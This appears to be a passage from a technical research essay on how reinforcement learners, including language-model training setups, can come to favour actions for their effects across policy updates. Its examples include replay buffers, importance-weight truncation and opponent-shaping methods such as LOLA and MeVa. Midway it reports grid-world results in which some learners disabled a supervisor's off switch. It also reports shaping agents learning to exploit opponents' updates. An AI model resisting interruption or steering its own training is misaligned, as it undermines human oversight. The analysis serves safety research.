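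The cooperative runs don't contradict the theorem, because their policy never settles and their exploration rate stays at 10%. Bell and colleagues also analysed learners whose policy keeps changing while the share of each action approaches a limit. If two actions both keep a positive share, always taking one must earn the same as always taking the other. In the unit test, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −½, so a lasting mixture is impossible once exploration fades.

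Another of their theorems shows that the share of cooperation can approach 100%, even though the learner still tries defection infinitely often, if always defecting earns less than always cooperating. A random defection may look attractive at first, but the value of defecting collapses once the learner adopts it. This is the flipping cycle, with the periods of defection taking up an ever smaller share of the time. The theorem doesn't show that a learner will reach this state, and it ignores the one-step delay between the policy and the hidden state in the unit test.

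In some other problems, even the action shares seem not to settle. Bell and colleagues tested a learner that, like Krueger and colleagues', kept sample averages. It played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the same action probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learner's favourite action kept changing in a cycle, and each change took more steps than the last because an average over a longer record changes more slowly.

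A learner can also take one box because it has a model of how the reward depends on its policy, which Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner lacks. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. The agent chose one box in Newcomb's problem.

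### How fragile is the effect?

The special start is a serious limitation of the Q-learning experiment, since an ordinary start never led to cooperation. Starting values also matter in the related work. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations began with values higher than any the learners could earn, and Bertrand and colleagues' proof also requires optimistic starting values. Optimistic starting values are a common way to encourage exploration, so engineers may use them for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

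The averaging rule matters just as much. Many Q-learners use a constant step size, which moves the value a fixed fraction of the way toward each new reward. In the unit test with a discount of zero, this breaks the cycle. Take a step size of 0.1 and values of −0.05 for cooperating and −0.10 for defecting:

1. A random defection after cooperation earns 0.5 and lifts the value of defecting to −0.04, which puts it ahead.
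2. A second defection earns −0.5 and lowers that value to −0.086, so cooperating is ahead again.
3. The return to cooperation follows a defection and earns −1. The value of cooperating falls to −0.145, and defecting is back in front.

Each later return to cooperation has the same result, and the value of cooperating falls to −0.23, then −0.31, then −0.38, until the learner defects almost all the time. A smaller step size only slows this down, because each return still lowers the value of cooperating by more than the margin by which defecting had fallen behind. With sample averages, cooperating can keep the higher value because a long record of cooperation dilutes the loss. In the earlier table, the reward of −1 moved the average by only 0.001.

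Two learners playing each other can keep up the cycle even with a constant step size, which was 0.05 in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations. When both return to cooperating at nearly the same time, neither spends long cooperating against a defector. In the unit test, by contrast, the first cooperative step after a defection always earns the worst reward.

It is also unclear whether the cooperation lasts. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that if the learners keep exploring at a constant but very low rate, in the long run they spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Reaching it can take extremely long, and the time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. They criticise Banchio and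 Mantegazza's analysis for relying on vanishingly small updates, and their own analysis uses step sizes that stay well above zero.

Xu and Zhao also note that in many simulation studies, high prices don't last when the discount factor is small. This counts against expecting stable cooperation from fully myopic learners with a constant step size. Their proof doesn't cover sample averages, whose step size shrinks as the record grows. But the 50,000-step runs are weak evidence that cooperation lasts under that rule, because the average eventually moves so slowly that a drift toward defection could look like stability. After 1,000 steps with an average of −0.07 for cooperating, it would take about 600 cooperative steps in a row with a reward of −1 to bring that average down to −0.45. After 50,000 steps, it would take about 30,000.

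The unit test is also small, with two actions, no observations and a benefit that arrives exactly one step later. If a policy has many actions, or the benefit comes after a long and variable delay, the learner may be taking a different action when the reward arrives, and the reward then counts toward the wrong action. Large systems rarely keep one running average per action, but many train on a mix of old data from many past policies, and that mix can contain the same correlation.

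## Replaying old data: when weighting removes the incentive and when clipping restores it

A replay buffer mixes data from many past policies by design, and training on this mixture can favour an action for its effects across updates, even with a discount factor of zero. Whether this happens depends mostly on how the learner weights the old records.

### How a buffer reuses an action

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the replay buffer of DQN, a Q-learning network that plays Atari games. The buffer keeps the latest million steps. DQN makes one update for every four new steps and draws 32 stored steps at random for each update, so it trains on each step eight times on average. It can still train on a step almost 250,000 updates after taking the action.

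Replaying a record doesn't by itself credit the action with anything new. With a discount of zero, every replay counts the same reward. If the discount is higher, Q-learning recomputes the target at each replay from its current estimate of the next state's value. The learner may have fitted that estimate to rewards that arrived after several updates, so replay gives a bootstrapping learner more chances to credit an old action for effects that came after an update.

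Replaying the same data many times can also inflate an action's estimated value. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that share features across similar states. A positive reward raises the action's value in the recorded state and, through the shared features, in the next state. The target includes that next value, so each replay pushes the estimate higher. In the idealised case of one record replayed forever, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward r of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99.

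However, a store of older data makes it harder for any single episode to shift the learner's estimates. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained agents that reciprocate when another player's actions raise or lower their expected return. The agents use data from several past episodes to estimate the return they would otherwise have expected. If they used only the latest data, the other player could easily manipulate this estimate.

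DQN samples its buffer uniformly. Schaul and colleagues instead replayed records with larger TD errors more often, which beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. The chance P of drawing a record is proportional to the size of its TD error raised to a power α, where α = 0 gives uniform sampling. To compensate for the oversampling, the learner multiplies each update by the weight (1/(N·P))^β, where N is the number of records in the buffer, and raises β to 1 by the end of training. These weights correct for how the learner draws records from the buffer, but not for which policy chose the actions in them.

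### The unit test on a mixed buffer

Take the unit test with a discount of zero and the previous action hidden. Suppose a policy that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10% of the time have each contributed 100 steps. The buffer then holds, on average:

| Previous action (hidden) | Present action | Reward | Records from the 90% policy | Records from the 10% policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
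| Cooperated | Cooperates | 0 | 81 | 1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Defected | Defects | −0.5 | 1 | 81 |

These records give the pooled averages from the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, −0.18 for cooperating and −0.32 for defecting, which favour cooperating.

Importance weights can remove the paradox. The learner weights each record by the action's probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. If the policy being evaluated cooperates half the time, a cooperative record from the 90% policy has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and one from the 10% policy has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 cooperative records from the first policy then have a total weight of 50, as do the 10 from the second. Cooperating now averages −0.50, halfway between −0.10 and −0.90, and defecting averages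 0, halfway between 0.40 and −0.40, so defecting is ahead by exactly 0.5.

The drawback is noise, because ten of the hundred cooperative records carry half of the weight. The weighted average is only about as precise as an average of 36 equally weighted records. Engineers therefore often truncate the weights by capping them at a maximum. The table shows averages divided by the total weight:

| Weights | Cooperating | Defecting | Favoured action | Equivalent number of records per action |
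|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.18 | −0.32 | Cooperate | 100 |
| Exact | −0.50 | 0.00 | Defect | 36 |
| Truncated at 2 | −0.33 | −0.17 | Defect | 72 |
| Truncated at 1 | −0.23 | −0.27 | Cooperate | 95 |
| Based on the buffer's average probability | −0.18 | −0.32 | Cooperate | 100 |

With a cap of 1, the cooperative records from the two policies have total weights of 50 and 10. Most of the weight again belongs to the policy that usually started from a good state, so cooperating looks better. Above a cap of about 1.15, it no longer does.

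The last row shows what happens if engineers haven't stored the behaviour probabilities and estimate them from the buffer. Half of the records are cooperative, so the estimated probability of each action is 0.5. Every weight is then 1, and the averages don't change. To remove the paradox, the learner needs the probability of each action under the particular policy that took it.

Correcting for prioritised sampling can restore the unwanted preference for cooperating. With α = 0.6 and no sampling weights, the estimates settle at about −0.28 for cooperating and −0.22 for defecting. Defecting has the higher estimate because the learner oversamples the less common rewards, which are −1 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. Full sampling weights (β = 1) remove this distortion and return the estimates to −0.18 and −0.32, which favour cooperating.

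The result in this illustrative example depends on the two policies being very different. If one cooperates with probability ½ + d and the other with probability ½ − d, pooling favours cooperation only when d is above 0.35, which means cooperation rates of roughly 85% and 15% at the threshold. With policies at 60% and 40%, defecting would be ahead by 0.46 even without weights. Successive versions of a policy are usually much closer than 90% and 10%, so the effect is more likely if the buffer contains much older data or the policy has changed abruptly.

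### The next rounds of data

The learner's preference also affects what enters the buffer next. Suppose the learner adds 100 steps per round and never deletes anything. It cooperates 90% of the time if cooperating has the higher average, and 10% of the time otherwise. Without weights, and ignoring the single step at each change of policy, the averages develop as follows:

| Steps from the 90% policy | Steps from the 10% policy | Cooperating | Defecting | Next round |
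|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −0.180 | −0.320 | Mostly cooperates |
| 200 | 100 | −0.142 | −0.255 | Mostly cooperates |
| 300 | 100 | −0.129 | −0.200 | Mostly cooperates |
| 400 | 100 | −0.122 | −0.154 | Mostly cooperates |
| 500 | 100 | −0.117 | −0.114 | Mostly defects |
| 500 | 200 | −0.134 | −0.226 | Mostly cooperates |

Each cooperative round makes the buffer more uniform, and defecting looks better when the data comes from a single policy. After four such rounds, defecting is slightly ahead. One round of defecting then puts cooperating ahead again. In the long run, the learner mostly cooperates in about five rounds out of six, which is a slower version of the flipping cycle. The outcome again depends on the starting data. If the 90% policy had supplied less than about 17% of the original records, defecting would have been ahead and the learner would have kept defecting.

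With exact weights, defecting leads cooperating by 0.5 whatever the mixture. Defecting also stays ahead in every round when the weights are capped at 2, but when they are capped at 1, the learner mostly cooperates in about two-thirds of the rounds.

This learner always weights toward a fixed 50% policy, but most algorithms weight toward the current policy. With that weighting, a cap of 1 makes cooperating look better on the original buffer if the current policy cooperates between 30% and 70% of the time. Fresh data quickly reverses this. If a policy that cooperates 60% of the time adds 100 of its own steps, cooperating averages −0.30 and defecting −0.09. A cap of 1 therefore restores the incentive only while records from very different policies make up most of the data.

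Replayed data can also push a policy gradient toward cooperating. On fresh data, REINFORCE raises θ for a 50% policy by 0.125 times the learning rate per step, toward defecting. If the same policy trains on the original mixed buffer without weights, the average change is −0.035 times the learning rate, toward cooperating. Exact weights restore the change to +0.125. Truncating the weights at 1 gives −0.005, which removes the push toward defecting and leaves a very weak push toward cooperating.

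### Truncation in V-trace and Retrace

In practice, engineers use truncated weights mostly because they learn well from slightly old data. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a system in which many actor programs collect experience while a central learner keeps updating the policy. By the time a rollout reaches the learner, the policy may have changed several times. The system corrects for this with a method called V-trace. For a current policy π and a behaviour policy μ, it uses two truncated weights:

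ρₜ = min(ρ̄, π(aₜ|xₜ)/μ(aₜ|xₜ)) and cₜ = min(c̄, π(aₜ|xₜ)/μ(aₜ|xₜ))

Here xₜ is the state. The critic's target for the state at step s is its old estimate plus a sum of later TD errors:

vₛ = V(xₛ) + Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ … cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)]

The cap c̄ limits how strongly later errors affect earlier estimates, which changes the speed of learning but not the final result. The cap ρ̄ changes the result itself. If the critic can represent every state's value exactly, it converges to the value of the policy

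π_ρ̄(a|x) = min(ρ̄ μ(a|x), π(a|x)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄ μ(b|x), π(b|x))

This policy ranges from the current policy, when there is no cap, to the behaviour policy, when the cap is near zero.

The formula also explains the reversal in the buffer example. With ρ̄ = 1 and a current policy that cooperates 50% of the time, the actions in the 90% policy's records count as if they came from a policy that cooperates 83% of the time, and those in the 10% policy's records as if they came from one that cooperates 17% of the time. Truncation brings the two groups closer, but the present action still gives a lot of information about the hidden state. With a discount of zero, V-trace's policy update in the unit test is the same as REINFORCE with truncated weights, so on this buffer it moves the policy slightly toward cooperating.

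Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1. They had tried 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, and 1 worked best. They tested V-trace on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, both without replay and with half of each batch drawn from a replay buffer. Replay raised V-trace's scores on all five tasks, for example from 229 to 251 on an exploration task. Without off-policy correction, replay lowered the scores on all five. So engineers have a good practical reason to choose the cap that restores the incentive in the buffer example.

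Retrace, an earlier method, learns action values instead of state values. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each later TD error by a product of coefficients, one for each action in between:

c = λ min(1, π(a|x)/μ(a|x))

The alternatives each have a weakness. A product of uncapped ratios can have very large or even infinite variance. Using λ alone guarantees convergence only if the behaviour policy is similar to the current policy. The tree-backup method uses λπ(a|x), which cuts off long returns unnecessarily when the policies are almost the same. Munos and colleagues prove that Retrace's estimates converge to the current policy's true action values for any behaviour policy. The cap doesn't bias the result because the target already averages over the current policy's actions in the next state, and the coefficients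 determine only how much later evidence the learner uses.

The proof assumes an observed state, so it doesn't cover the unit test with the previous action hidden. Retrace weights only the actions that come after the one it is valuing, so with a discount of zero the later terms vanish and the plain averages of −0.18 and −0.32 remain. If the learner observed the previous action, it would keep separate estimates for each state, and defecting would have the higher estimate in both, even without weights.

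### How PPO's clipping differs

Papers often call truncation "clipping", but PPO's clipping works differently. Truncation keeps a record in the update with a smaller weight. PPO's clipping removes a record's gradient, but only when the ratio has risen too far for a positive advantage or fallen too far for a negative one. An action with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 therefore still contributes to the update, weighted by the full ratio.

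The difference is large enough to change the sign in the buffer example. Suppose PPO uses each record's own behaviour probability in the ratio, the buffer's average reward as its baseline, and ε = 0.2. The first gradient step for a 50% policy changes θ by +0.0625 times the learning rate per record. This is half the change that exact weights give, but it still favours defecting.

The choice of denominator matters more here than the clipping. If the program uses the policy at the start of the update as the denominator for every record, all the ratios start at 1 and the old data is used without correction. The first gradient step is then −0.035, toward cooperating. To correct for the age of the data, the program needs a second weight that compares the policy at the start of the update with the policy that generated the data.

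### What the weights leave uncorrected

Even exact weights on the present action don't correct for how often old policies acted in each hidden state. Half of the hidden states in the mixed buffer are "cooperated", but a current policy that cooperates 10% of the time would be in that state only 10% of the time. Its actual averages would be −0.90 for cooperating and −0.40 for defecting, instead of the weighted −0.50 and 0. In both cases, defecting averages 0.5 more than cooperating.

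In other tasks, hidden states in old data can reverse which action is preferred. Suppose patient users rate a clarifying question from a support assistant at 8 and a direct answer at 7, while impatient users rate them at 4 and 6. In last month's data, 80% of users were patient, so asking averaged 7.2 and answering averaged 6.8. If only 40% are patient after a month with the current assistant, asking averages 5.6 and answering averages 6.4. Weighting the assistant's actions doesn't fix this, since the records don't show who was patient.

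The learner could in principle also weight all the earlier actions that produced the hidden state, but these weights multiply, and their product soon becomes too noisy to use. For example, a ratio of 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and the user's patience may depend on weeks of conversations.

Importance weights also don't correct for changes in the environment or the people who give rewards. If a company tells its raters in June to penalise long answers, the scores from May still reflect the old standard. The ratio compares two policies' probabilities for the same action, so it contains no information about the raters. An assistant may itself have caused such a change, for instance by getting users accustomed to long answers.

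Weighting also cannot recover experience that never entered the buffer. Schaul and colleagues set aside the question of which experience to store, and some newer methods store selectively. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, describes one, RLEP, that mixes verified successes from earlier runs into every update. Another, ARPO, adds a stored success when all fresh attempts at a task have failed.

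Suppose a learner in the unit test stores only records with a reward of at least 0 and learns to imitate them. All of these records follow a cooperative action. In the mixed buffer, 82 of them are cooperative and 18 are defections, so the learned policy cooperates 82% of the time. Exact weights would give the two actions equal totals, because whether a record is stored depends only on the previous action. But the learner would still treat rewards of 0 and 0.5 as equally good and miss the advantage of defecting.

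### When off-policy learning hides an incentive

Off-policy learning can also hide an incentive that an on-policy method would reveal. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied how a learner responds to a human who sometimes interrupts it. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth only 0.5, so it stays indoors.

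Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, even if the interruption forces a different one. With enough exploration, Q-learning therefore converges to the best policy for the task without interruptions. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action taken next, so interruptions lower its estimates.

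In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples with γ = 0.5, a course of action is worth 2 if uninterrupted, and a safer alternative is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the alternative. A small change fixes this by having the learner draw the next action from its own uninterrupted policy when it computes the target. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can be fixed as easily.

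Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a method ignores interruptions depends on whether its target assumes that the policy's own choice will be carried out. The previous result suggests that off-policy methods ignore interruptions and on-policy methods don't, but the modified form of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores them. In a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa didn't disable the off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which selects policies by their total reward, learned to disable it.

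Ignoring modified actions can also be harmful. In another grid world, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it, while agents trained with the other two methods learned to avoid it.

A policy update can be seen as another way of modifying later actions. A Q-learner values the next state as if the best action will follow, whatever the next version does, so it gives an action no separate credit for steering the update toward a better policy. Training on observed returns, as in the subscription example, does count what later versions did.

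This protection covers only how later actions are chosen. If an action changes the environment in a way the learner can observe, Q-learning with a positive discount factor is designed to credit the action for that change. The proofs also assume that the learner observes the state, so they don't rule out the cooperation that Krueger and colleagues found when the previous action was hidden.

### Stale data in language-model training

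Language-model training makes less use of old data than DQN did. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes current methods as overwhelmingly on-policy. One reason is that generating text takes fewer resources than collecting experience in the physical world.

However, even data that a developer uses only once may be several updates old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous training as the standard way to scale up. Some processors keep generating responses while others update the model, so no processor has to wait for the slowest response. The paper's method ran 2.46 times faster per step than synchronous training and remained stable with data 50 updates old.

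*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this delay into the time spent writing a response and the time the finished response waits to be used. Harder problems tend to need longer responses, which become staler while the model writes them. Discarding the stalest data may therefore remove too many hard problems, which is another way data selection can bias training.

Developers usually correct for the delay with a ratio for each token, but this solves only part of the problem. *COPC* (2026) points out that a token can have the right weight while its advantage still depends on how an older policy continued the response. Suppose an old version often began a good proof but failed to finish it, whereas the current version would succeed. Even if the opening tokens are weighted correctly, their advantages are still computed from the recorded failures. *COPC* therefore also weights the TD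 errors that make up the advantage, keeping those weights between a lower and an upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues address a similar bias in the critic. In a long task, the reward arrives only at the end. If the correction covers only the next few tokens and the critic estimates the rest, the target doesn't include the reward. If the correction covers the whole response, the product of ratios can grow or shrink exponentially. Their method corrects a limited number of tokens and gives the observed outcome after them a constant weight. The target then includes the reward, but its later part still reflects what the old policy did.

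Truncation bias is also a practical concern in these systems. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that capping each response's ratio separately leaves a bias even when groups become very large. Its method, GMC-GRPO, instead scales down a whole group when the group's average ratio exceeds a limit, and the bias disappears as the group grows. The exact weights in the unit test's mixed buffer average 1, so if the whole buffer counted as one group, any limit above 1 would leave them unchanged and keep defecting ahead by 0.5.

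*Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens PPO-style limits for tokens with unusually large ratios and leaves the limits for ordinary tokens unchanged. It bases this adjustment on the observed mismatch between policies, whatever its cause.

Even for new data, the recorded probabilities may be inconsistent with those computed in training, because developers often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because they differ in numerical precision and the order of calculations. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference was small on average but reached 1.0, the largest possible, for some extreme tokens, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other a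 probability near 0.

*QaRL* (2026) therefore keeps two ratios. One compares the changing policy with the policy at the start of the update, as in PPO, and the other corrects for the difference between the two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a correction applies to the next token given the earlier text, but not to how often that earlier text would have occurred. Numerical mismatch alone gives a system no reason to favour later rewards. But when the data also comes from different policies in a persistent environment, using the wrong program's probabilities can make the weights inaccurate.

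Some developers are also bringing back replay. *ReFlow* (2026) uses it in asynchronous training to reduce how many new responses the system has to generate. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps each batch of fresh responses and adds old ones with large positive or negative advantages. It deletes responses above a set age because language models change quickly during training. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method outperformed both ordinary GRPO and simpler forms of replay. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers a record's priority as it ages, which keeps old records with large errors from dominating the sample.

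These projects evaluate their methods by benchmark scores, speed and stability. No published work appears to measure whether stale or replayed data gives a language model cross-update incentives. Mathematics benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal any, because the answer to one problem doesn't affect the next. Old data would still come from a mixture of policies, but without a persistent hidden state it couldn't produce the correlation in the unit test.

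The risk is greater when a model learns from returning users or keeps files between tasks. To test for it directly, researchers could give a language model a series of tasks in which each answer secretly affects the next task's reward. They could train separate copies on fresh data, stale data with exact weights, and stale data with truncated weights, then compare how often each copy gives up immediate reward to get more after an update.

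## Critics that do take future updates into account

In the earlier REINFORCE example, asking a clarifying question on Monday was worth an extra 0.19 on Tuesday through the policy's parameter θ, which an ordinary critic doesn't receive as input. If the support assistant's critic did receive θ, it could learn that a version with parameter θ earns 7 + σ(θ) per conversation, where σ is the logistic function. The learner could then forecast that θ would become 0.4 after asking and −0.35 after answering at once. With a discount of 0.9 per update, asking is worth 8 + 0.9 × 7.60 = 14.84 and answering is worth 7 + 0.9 × 7.41 = 13.67. The gap is 1.17 instead of 1, and the extra 0.17 is credit for the effect on the update.

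To estimate how an action will affect later rewards by changing the next update, a system needs a critic that can distinguish good parameters from bad ones and a prediction of how the action will change them. Researchers have built both, though mostly for other purposes.

### Critics that see the parameters but hold them fixed

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained a network to predict a policy's return from a description of the policy. The policy is itself a neural network with too many parameters to be a convenient input, so they described it by a "fingerprint", its responses to a small set of artificial states. Training adjusts these states until the responses are informative. The researchers then changed a policy's parameters to raise the predicted return. Without any new experience, this produced policies better than all those in the training data.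 *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) found that very short fingerprints can be enough. A random policy could learn optimal behaviour for a simulated swimming robot from being shown how to act in just three such states, and for a hopping robot from five.

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines three critics that take the policy's parameters θ as input: V(θ), V(s, θ) and Q(s, a, θ). Each estimates the return from following the policy with θ held fixed, so none of them accounts for future updates.

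Even so, such a critic can make a myopic learner cooperate in the unit test. Take a discount of zero, a hidden previous action and a policy that defects with probability p. Cooperating then earns −p on average and defecting earns ½ − p, so Q(a, θ) puts defecting ahead by ½ for every θ. But both values fall as p rises, because a policy that defects more often starts from a worse state. Faccio and colleagues' exact gradient includes a term for how Q itself changes with θ, which most earlier methods drop. If a higher θ makes defecting more likely, the two terms are

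½ p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = −½ p(1 − p)

The first term is the REINFORCE update, which pushes toward defecting. The second is twice as large and pushes toward cooperating. If the learner could observe the previous action, the second term would be zero at a discount factor of zero, because the immediate reward would depend only on the observed state and the current action. When the previous action is hidden, the critic compares whole policies, each in the situations it creates, much as population-based training does.

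### Anticipating other learners' updates

Work on forecasting updates comes mainly from research on several learners that train together. The standard test in this research is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play repeatedly and can respond to each other's past moves. In the usual version, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Ordinary policy-gradient learners usually end up defecting.

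Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, in which each player takes the other's next update into account. Player 1 asks how well it would do after player 2 has taken one ordinary gradient step, and adjusts its own parameters to influence that step. Its update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected returns, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first gradient term is the ordinary one. In the second, ∇₂V₁ gives the changes in player 2's parameters that would help player 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ gives the effect of player 1's parameters on player 2's update. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes this influence, called shaping, from merely anticipating the opponent's step and preparing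 for it.

With exact gradients, two LOLA players averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for two ordinary learners. The LOLA players learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. But LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong whenever the opponent also uses LOLA, and instead trains a model of the updates to be consistent with what the players actually do.

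*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) looks further ahead with a method called Meta-MAPG, which searches for starting parameters that do well over a series of updates. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) divides its gradient into three terms, for the player's current behaviour, that player's own later learning and the other players' later learning. LOLA lacks the second term.

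*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that needs no formula for the opponent's update. It treats each episode as one step of a larger game. Between episodes, the opponent updates and a learned rule picks M-FOS's next policy. Ordinary PPO can train this rule, because all the opponent's updates fall within what PPO treats as one long episode. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a formula that builds opponent shaping directly into PPO's advantages, by adding the product of the agent's own past advantages and the opponent's present one. If recent steps have gone better than expected for the agent, actions that benefit the opponent become more likely.

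*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Its method, ShapeLLM, also uses PPO. The opponent updates after every episode of 20 rounds, but the shaping model updates only after five episodes. The shaping model's prompt contains the last moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, which it can use to track how the opponent is changing. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaping model learned to steer its opponent into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and toward coordination in cooperative games. Training credited the shaping model's actions with rewards that came after several of the opponent's updates but before the shaping model's own next update.

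### Meta-value learning

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, apply bootstrapping to the sequence of updates itself. Their method, MeVa, gives each set of parameters x a meta-value:

V(x) = f(x) + γ V(x′)

Here f(x) is the current performance of the policy with parameters x, and x′ denotes the parameters after the next update. The equation has the same form as an ordinary critic's, but each time step is now an update, so γ discounts performance per update. With two players, x contains both players' parameters, and each player has its own f and V.

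For a small example, suppose a support assistant has three possible versions. Version A scores 7, and further updates leave it unchanged. Version B scores only 6, but the next update turns it into version C, which scores 9 and then stays the same. With γ = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, repeated application of the equation gives:

| Round of estimation | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
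| 1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 12.75 | 15.75 |
| Limit | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Version B performs worse than A today, but B has the higher meta-value whenever γ is above one third, because B is one update away from C.

In MeVa, the updates aren't given in advance. Each player changes its parameters in the direction that increases its own meta-value, so x′ depends on the very function that the method is trying to learn. Cooijmans and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate V, as follows:

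1. Draw random starting policies for the players.
2. Run a series of updates, each following the gradient of the current estimate of V.
3. For each update, compute the TD error f(x) + γV(x′) − V(x), and adjust the network to reduce its square.
4. Start again with new policies.

The network's gradients are meaningless at first, so in the matrix games described below, the researchers had the network estimate only the value from the next update onward, and added the ordinary gradient of f. They also trained it on many discount factors at once. In a test on the prisoner's dilemma, training with a single discount factor led to mutual defection.

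The first experiment used a game in which each policy is a single number. Updates can settle at either of two points, and both players prefer the same one. Ordinary learners go to whichever point is nearer. LOLA reached the better point from only slightly more starting positions than ordinary learners did. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached it from every starting position tested.

The researchers then had MeVa play other methods in three repeated games. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows the average score per round:

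| Game | MeVa against an ordinary learner | MeVa against LOLA | MeVa against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.55 (opponent −2.00) | −1.15 (opponent −1.03) | −1.05 |
| Matching pennies | 0.24 (opponent −0.24) | 0.30 (opponent −0.30) | 0.00 |
| Chicken | 0.96 (opponent −0.98) | −0.23 (opponent 0.14) | −0.08 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa learned extortion, a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate while MeVa keeps most of the benefit. A fixed policy can do this too, so the result is weak evidence that MeVa exploits its opponent's updates. Matching pennies is better evidence because one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't, which makes extortion impossible. Cooijmans and colleagues conclude that MeVa's gains there must come from exploiting how its opponent learns.

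The methods differ in whose updates they anticipate:

| Method | Opponent's updates | Its own updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | None | None |
| LOLA | One, assumed to be an ordinary gradient step | None |
| COLA | One, consistent with the opponent also looking ahead | None |
| Meta-MAPG | Several, assumed to be ordinary gradient steps | Several, under the same assumption |
| M-FOS | Many, by any learning method | A learned rule picks each new policy |
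| ShapeLLM | Several, by any learning method | None |
| MeVa | All later ones, discounted | All later ones, discounted |

However, MeVa does not account for changes to its value network's own parameters, which also change during training but are not an input to V(x).

MeVa also assigns value to parameters instead of actions. To credit Monday's clarifying question, a learner would still have to work out how the question changes the next update, as in the example at the start of this section. V(x) also doesn't take the state of the environment as input. In the games tested, every evaluation restarts the game, so only the parameters carry over from one update to the next. The support assistant's users remember earlier conversations, so its critic would need both the parameters and the state of the users as input.

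In the unit test, the result depends on how the designer defines f. If f is a policy's long-run average reward, −p/2, its gradient favours cooperation even with a meta-discount of zero. If f is the immediate reward given the previous action, the critic also needs that action as an input. With small updates and one step per update, the learner then cooperates only if the meta-discount is above ½.

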